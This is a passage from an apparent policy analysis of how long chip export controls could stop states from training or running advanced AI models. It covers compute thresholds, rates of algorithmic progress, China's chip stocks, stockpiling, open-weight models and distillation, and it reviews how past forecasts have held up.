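A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield would require notification, needs about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. This assumes that the chips reach 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then performs 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.78 million seconds, or about 3.08 × 10²¹ operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run with the same result two years later needs a ninth as many chips, or about 3,600. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, needs only about 325 H100s today.

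These assumptions are more cautious than the ones in earlier sections, which had chips running at half their 8-bit peak. At that speed, 13,000 H100s could finish the larger run in 90 days. A state willing to let the run take a year at the slower speed assumed here would need only about 8,000.

Suppose that a state has 1,000 H100s, smuggles in 500 a year and loses 20 percent of its stock a year, equivalent to a chip life of about five years. With threefold algorithmic gains, it could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run after about 2.7 years. If suppliers stopped all the smuggling, it would take 4 years, about 15 months longer.

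The model is discouraging for enforcement because suppliers must divide a state's chip stock by *g* to delay it by one more year. That means removing two-thirds of its chips if gains are threefold, and nine-tenths if they are tenfold.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of *g* differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year. Their study mainly covered pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale of capability, has a central estimate of about six.

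Higher figures come from work that also counts post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, fits a line through those that reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

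The table gives the time until a state could match a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, assuming its stock stays constant. The choice of rate changes that time by years.

| Yearly gain | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 times | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 8 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 6 months |
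| 20 times | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 5 months |

MIRI's measure is closest to what a non-party state would experience, because such a state would mostly reproduce what others had already done. It is also the least certain, because few models have published figures for training compute and each line is therefore fitted to only a few points. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI found that some lines of this kind had absurdly steep slopes, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

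Even a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency looks suspicious over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's training would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and some from methods that help more as training runs get larger.

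In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how scale affects the gains from algorithmic improvements. They removed recent improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. They also trained two designs at several sizes: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with size, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

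Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more computing power have gained more from new algorithms than smaller ones have. If so, a small state could not count on the full rate of improvement. The evidence is thin, because all the experiments used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to 10²³. Epoch AI calculates that the extended trend would mean gains of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a state with 1,000 H100s would need 4.3 years to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run.

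Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest past algorithmic advances took large amounts of computing to develop and validate. Limited access to computing would therefore hold back a state that did its own research, but not one that could read about the methods or hire people who knew them.

The rate would also depend on the agreement. Part of the recent catch-up came from training small models on the outputs of stronger ones. If members stopped training stronger models and banned research into efficiency, as MIRI proposes, outsiders would have less to copy, and *g* would probably fall to three or below. If the agreement let members continue this work under supervision, *g* could stay much higher.

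Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. His estimate includes gains from both better algorithms and cheaper computing. A state that suppliers refuse to serve gets the better algorithms but not the full benefit of falling chip prices, so its costs should fall more slowly.

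### How much computing states already have

The United States has more than 30 million H100-equivalents, by Zakaria's estimate of October 2026. His most detailed count for China, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, dates from April 2026:

| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
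| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing China's AI companies need, and again got about 2.8 million. The match gives the figure some support, though the second estimate involved a lot of guessing.

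National totals can refer to where chips are, who owns them or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks owners and leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, and Chinese companies rent chips that count as American or Malaysian. For a control on supply, it is most useful to divide chips by who can cut them off. Hosts could end China's rentals at once, which would reduce its total to about 1.8 million, but they could do little about the remaining chips.

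At 32,500 H100s a run, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 55 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppliers therefore lost the chance to prevent China from doing runs of this size some time ago, and no plausible change to the assumptions alters that conclusion. Even if China could use only a tenth of its chips together, at half the assumed efficiency, it could still do nearly three such runs at once.

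Other countries have much less in total, but some of them have enough. Epoch AI's customs-based figures indicate that 72 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States are 72 percent of the total, the world has about 42 million, and countries other than the United States and China together have about 7.5 million.

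Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal in May 2025. But the total is so large that a country with just a tenth of 1 percent of it would have about 42,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under 90 days if the chips' owners pooled them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) charts only countries that have held more than 3 percent at some point, so it doesn't show which small states are near a tenth of 1 percent.

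Supplier leverage would therefore last longest over states that have hundreds or a few thousand chips. An agreement would have to control how rich countries with large data centres use the chips they already own.

### Fixed ceilings and a moving frontier

Denying a state chips works for longer if the aim is to keep it behind the leaders than if the aim is to keep it below a fixed ceiling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, a state with a constant stock of chips would fall behind the leaders in computing by another factor of five each year. Better algorithms would still improve its models, but they would improve the leaders' models too.

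This kind of leverage over China is still growing. If the largest run today is 10²⁶ FLOP and runs keep growing fivefold a year, then in about two and a half years a single run would occupy all 1.8 million of the H100-equivalents now in China for 90 days. If the largest run is already five times that size, this point is a year and a half away. China could postpone it by adding chips, but it would need to multiply its stock by five each year to keep up.

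Runs probably can't grow that fast for long. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of all chips. They may hold a much larger share within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and their growth would then depend more closely on total production. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, a single run would need all the chips now in China after about four and a half years.

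A country's total number of chips also matters less than how many one developer can use together. CSIS argued in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China could match the leading American training runs by concentrating its chips, even with far fewer overall. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that China's computing hardware is spread across many developers and tends to have more defects, which makes large runs much harder but not impossible. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes Nvidia's chief executive asking why China can't simply use four or ten times as many weaker chips. China could do this for a few large runs if its government made companies give up their chips. But each weaker chip also needs power, memory and connections, and Chinese factories are short of memory.

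MIRI's proposal would stop the frontier from advancing. If all members stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP, a non-party state could lead the world by passing that level, which would take only 325 H100s. If training became three times as efficient each year, the state would need only 12 after three years. Even if the ban on research slowed the gains to 1.5-fold a year, it would need fewer than 100 by then. A stricter ceiling would make denying chips ineffective sooner, so an agreement would have to depend more on finding and stopping training runs.

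### Whether a state can stockpile chips

Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they wear out and newer ones soon outclass them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that AI hardware lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working. Stored chips should last longer than chips in constant use, but a state that used them later would still need spare parts and working servers.

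China's purchases before each ban show how many chips a state can gather. By ChinaTalk's count, it legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. In the following year it bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia designed to fall outside the first ban. Together these chips have the computing power of about 217,000 H100s. If a fifth of the remaining chips had failed in each of the three years since the last of those sales, the equivalent of more than 110,000 H100s would be left, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

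DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used chips from this period to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. It reported using 2,048 H800s for about two months, or 2.8 million chip-hours. Under the worked example's assumptions, a run of that size would take about 2.1 million, so the assumptions are roughly right but somewhat optimistic. The United States banned sales of the H800 fourteen months before the release, too late to affect this run. DeepSeek's experience is therefore better evidence that buyers exploit delays than that chips last for many years.

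Belfield is right about the frontier. With leading runs growing fivefold a year, a stockpile large enough for today's leading run would be enough for only a twenty-fifth of the leading run in two years, even if no chips failed. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100, 32,500 chips would cost about $1 billion, and a government would have to keep spending far more to keep up with the frontier.

A state can get past a fixed ceiling by stockpiling chips. If a fifth of the stock fails each year while algorithms improve threefold, the stock becomes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as useful annually. A government could buy 650 H100s for about $20 million. After three years about 333 would still work, and they could train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. To enforce a low ceiling, suppliers would also have to count the chips they had already sold.

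### What denying chips does not reach

A state without enough chips to train a strong model can often download one. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and train it further. The best published models trail the best closed ones by months, so a state that relied on published models would usually be less than a year or two behind without doing a large training run of its own.

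Running a published model takes little hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Two ordinary servers with 16 H100s between them have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and its working data. MIRI would let people in member states own 16 H100s without declaring them. Models with similar abilities are also getting smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests.

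Chip controls can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. An agreement could forbid its members' companies to publish the weights of new models above some level of capability. This ban would cover the Chinese companies under a joint agreement, but under an allied agreement they could keep publishing, and each new release would increase what every state outside the agreement could do.

A state can also copy much of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it copied while using about 3 percent of the computing. If the same ratio held for a 10²⁶ FLOP model, about 1,000 H100s could produce the copy in 90 days. The ratio may well not hold, because DistilBERT was a small model for simple language tasks. A copy may also do well on tests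 but badly on unfamiliar work.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues from cases like DeepSeek that efficient algorithms, synthetic data and smuggling have made chips an outdated point of control. It says governments should also restrict who may query advanced models and on what scale. Such limits would make distillation harder, since copying a model this way requires a very large number of its answers. They would not stop the copying of a model whose weights are already public.

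DeepSeek's example supports only part of this argument. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 2,000 chips, and the controls on China could never have kept that many from a large company. The figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, so a state starting from nothing would need more. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies.

The limit is most noticeable in large-scale use. Suppose that 10 million people each have a model generate 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day, as they might if they used it for office work. If one H100 generated 1,500 tokens a second, the service would need about 7,700 H100s running day and night. The same country would need only a handful of H100s to run the model for a few thousand officials and researchers.

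Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that computing shortages are already holding Chinese companies back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing as the whole Chinese AI industry. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory reviewed Chinese commentary in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which links the lack of advanced chips to slower training and less capacity to serve users.

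Old chips also fall behind faster at running AI than at training it. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and connections, which especially help with running agents. A state that kept its old chips would therefore fall further behind in running agents than its total in H100-equivalents would suggest.

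The three uses give suppliers different amounts of time:

| What suppliers want to prevent | How long denying chips could work |
|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | As long as the largest runs keep growing and the state can't expand its stock at the same pace |
| Training at a fixed level, such as today's 10²⁶ FLOP | About one to five years for a state with 1,000 H100s |
| Use by a whole economy | Many years, because demand grows along with efficiency |
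| Use by a small group | Hardly at all |

Many of the most serious misuses of AI, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, require running a model only on a small scale, so denying chips does little to prevent them once a capable model is public. Chip controls do more to limit military or economic uses that require running many copies of a model at once.

### How well past forecasts have done

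In the best-known forecast, from 2019, CSET judged that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Seven years later, the forecast looks likely to be right, because China's planned output of immersion machines is still a small fraction of ASML's. But three years remain, and people could disagree about what counts as "competitive".

CSET also expected that coordinated controls on lithography could keep China dependent on imported chips for high-end AI in the near to medium term. This prediction was less accurate, partly because governments did not restrict immersion machines until 2023. China used the machines it had imported to make its own AI chips. CSIS notes that SMIC's 7-nanometre process of 2022 went well beyond what experts had thought possible with these machines.

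In late 2023, CNAS judged that few smuggled chips were reaching China but correctly expected larger smuggling schemes, which emerged within a year.

CSIS forecast that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk later counted about 4.4 million in China, also excluding smuggled chips. The CSIS forecast for China was nearly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's figure, and 1.9 million Huawei chips, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.25 million, while leaving out about 1.2 million chips from other Chinese designers.

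ChinaTalk's figure of 4.4 million chips is equivalent to only about 1.4 million H100s. Counting chips made China appear to have a third of the United States' computing power, when it had much less. An agreement that limited the number of chips each state could have would have the same flaw.

CSIS relayed reports that Huawei aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machine by 2026 and mass-produce them by 2027. Mass production in 2027 now seems very unlikely because the Chinese prototype is still unproven. CSIS also thought that China could build clusters to match those of leading American companies, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China may have larger clusters that outsiders have not identified.

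Forecasts made in 2026 pay more attention to memory and lithography, and they expect China to stay further behind. They differ mainly in what they measure:

- Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.
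- Brown's figure of about a tenth of American output through 2035 is a ceiling, not a prediction.
- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031.

The third forecast can be consistent with the others because it measures shares in gigawatts of power, which gives more weight to inefficient chips, and counts all the chips that China owns, including imports. If China's share reached 15 percent while its factories made only a few percent of new chips, most of the growth would have to come from imported or smuggled chips.

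The record so far suggests that forecasts about chipmaking tools deserve more confidence than forecasts about chips. Analysts have been roughly right that China would take a long time to make its own lithography machines, but worse at predicting what chips Chinese engineers could make with imported ones. This record covers only seven years and a handful of forecasts, and it is too early to check the forecasts for the 2030s.

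### The answer for China

Denying China finished chips can no longer keep it from training at 10²⁶ FLOP, but can still limit how close China gets to the largest training runs and how widely it can use AI. The Institute for Progress calls restricting chips the best way to increase the American lead in the short term.

In the model, how long supplier leverage lasts depends about equally on controls on memory and action against smuggling. If a state's yearly supply stays constant and a fifth of its chips wear out each year, its stock settles at five times the yearly supply. Huawei's target implies an output of about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs a year after packaging losses, equivalent to roughly 460,000 H100s. That output alone would support a stock of 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than China has now. If a lack of foreign memory cut the output to a quarter, the stock would settle below 600,000.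 Smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, would add 2.4 million to the stock.

Controls on memory will probably weaken first. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030. After that, the main limit would be the weaker performance of Chinese chips, which depends on lithography.

Refusing to sell lithography machines takes longer to work but should remain effective longest. Based on forecasts by Brown and the AI Futures Project, this leverage could last into the 2030s, but it might begin to fade several years earlier if Aishengna meets its targets and its machines work well.

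Ending servicing could affect China's output within a year, if CNAS is right about how quickly the machines would degrade. The least certain estimate is how long the effect would last. A reasonable guess is that Chinese engineers would need two to five years to learn the maintenance. Some machines would be beyond repair by then.

### The answer for states without a chip industry

Suppliers' main leverage over these states is refusing to sell them finished chips, and how long it lasts depends on the compute limit. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it lasts almost no time, because most governments already have 325 H100s or could get them. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it lasts about one to five years against a state with 1,000 H100s, and less if the state smuggles chips successfully. Such a state could not keep up with the frontier while training runs keep growing and suppliers stay united.

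Renting chips can reduce these periods to zero. If no host objected, a state that owns no chips could rent 32,500 of them for 90 days and keep the model it trained.

Refusing to supply chipmaking equipment would keep most of these states from making advanced AI chips for decades, but would barely affect their AI in the meantime. For a state like India, which plans a fab for older chips, suppliers would have to decide whether to refuse before they delivered the machines.

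Servicing would give suppliers more leverage over such a fab than over China's fabs, because the country would have few spare machines and few engineers who could repair them. But older processes tolerate more error, so the fab might keep making simple chips for a year or more after the suppliers' last visit. It could make enough of them to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a few days.
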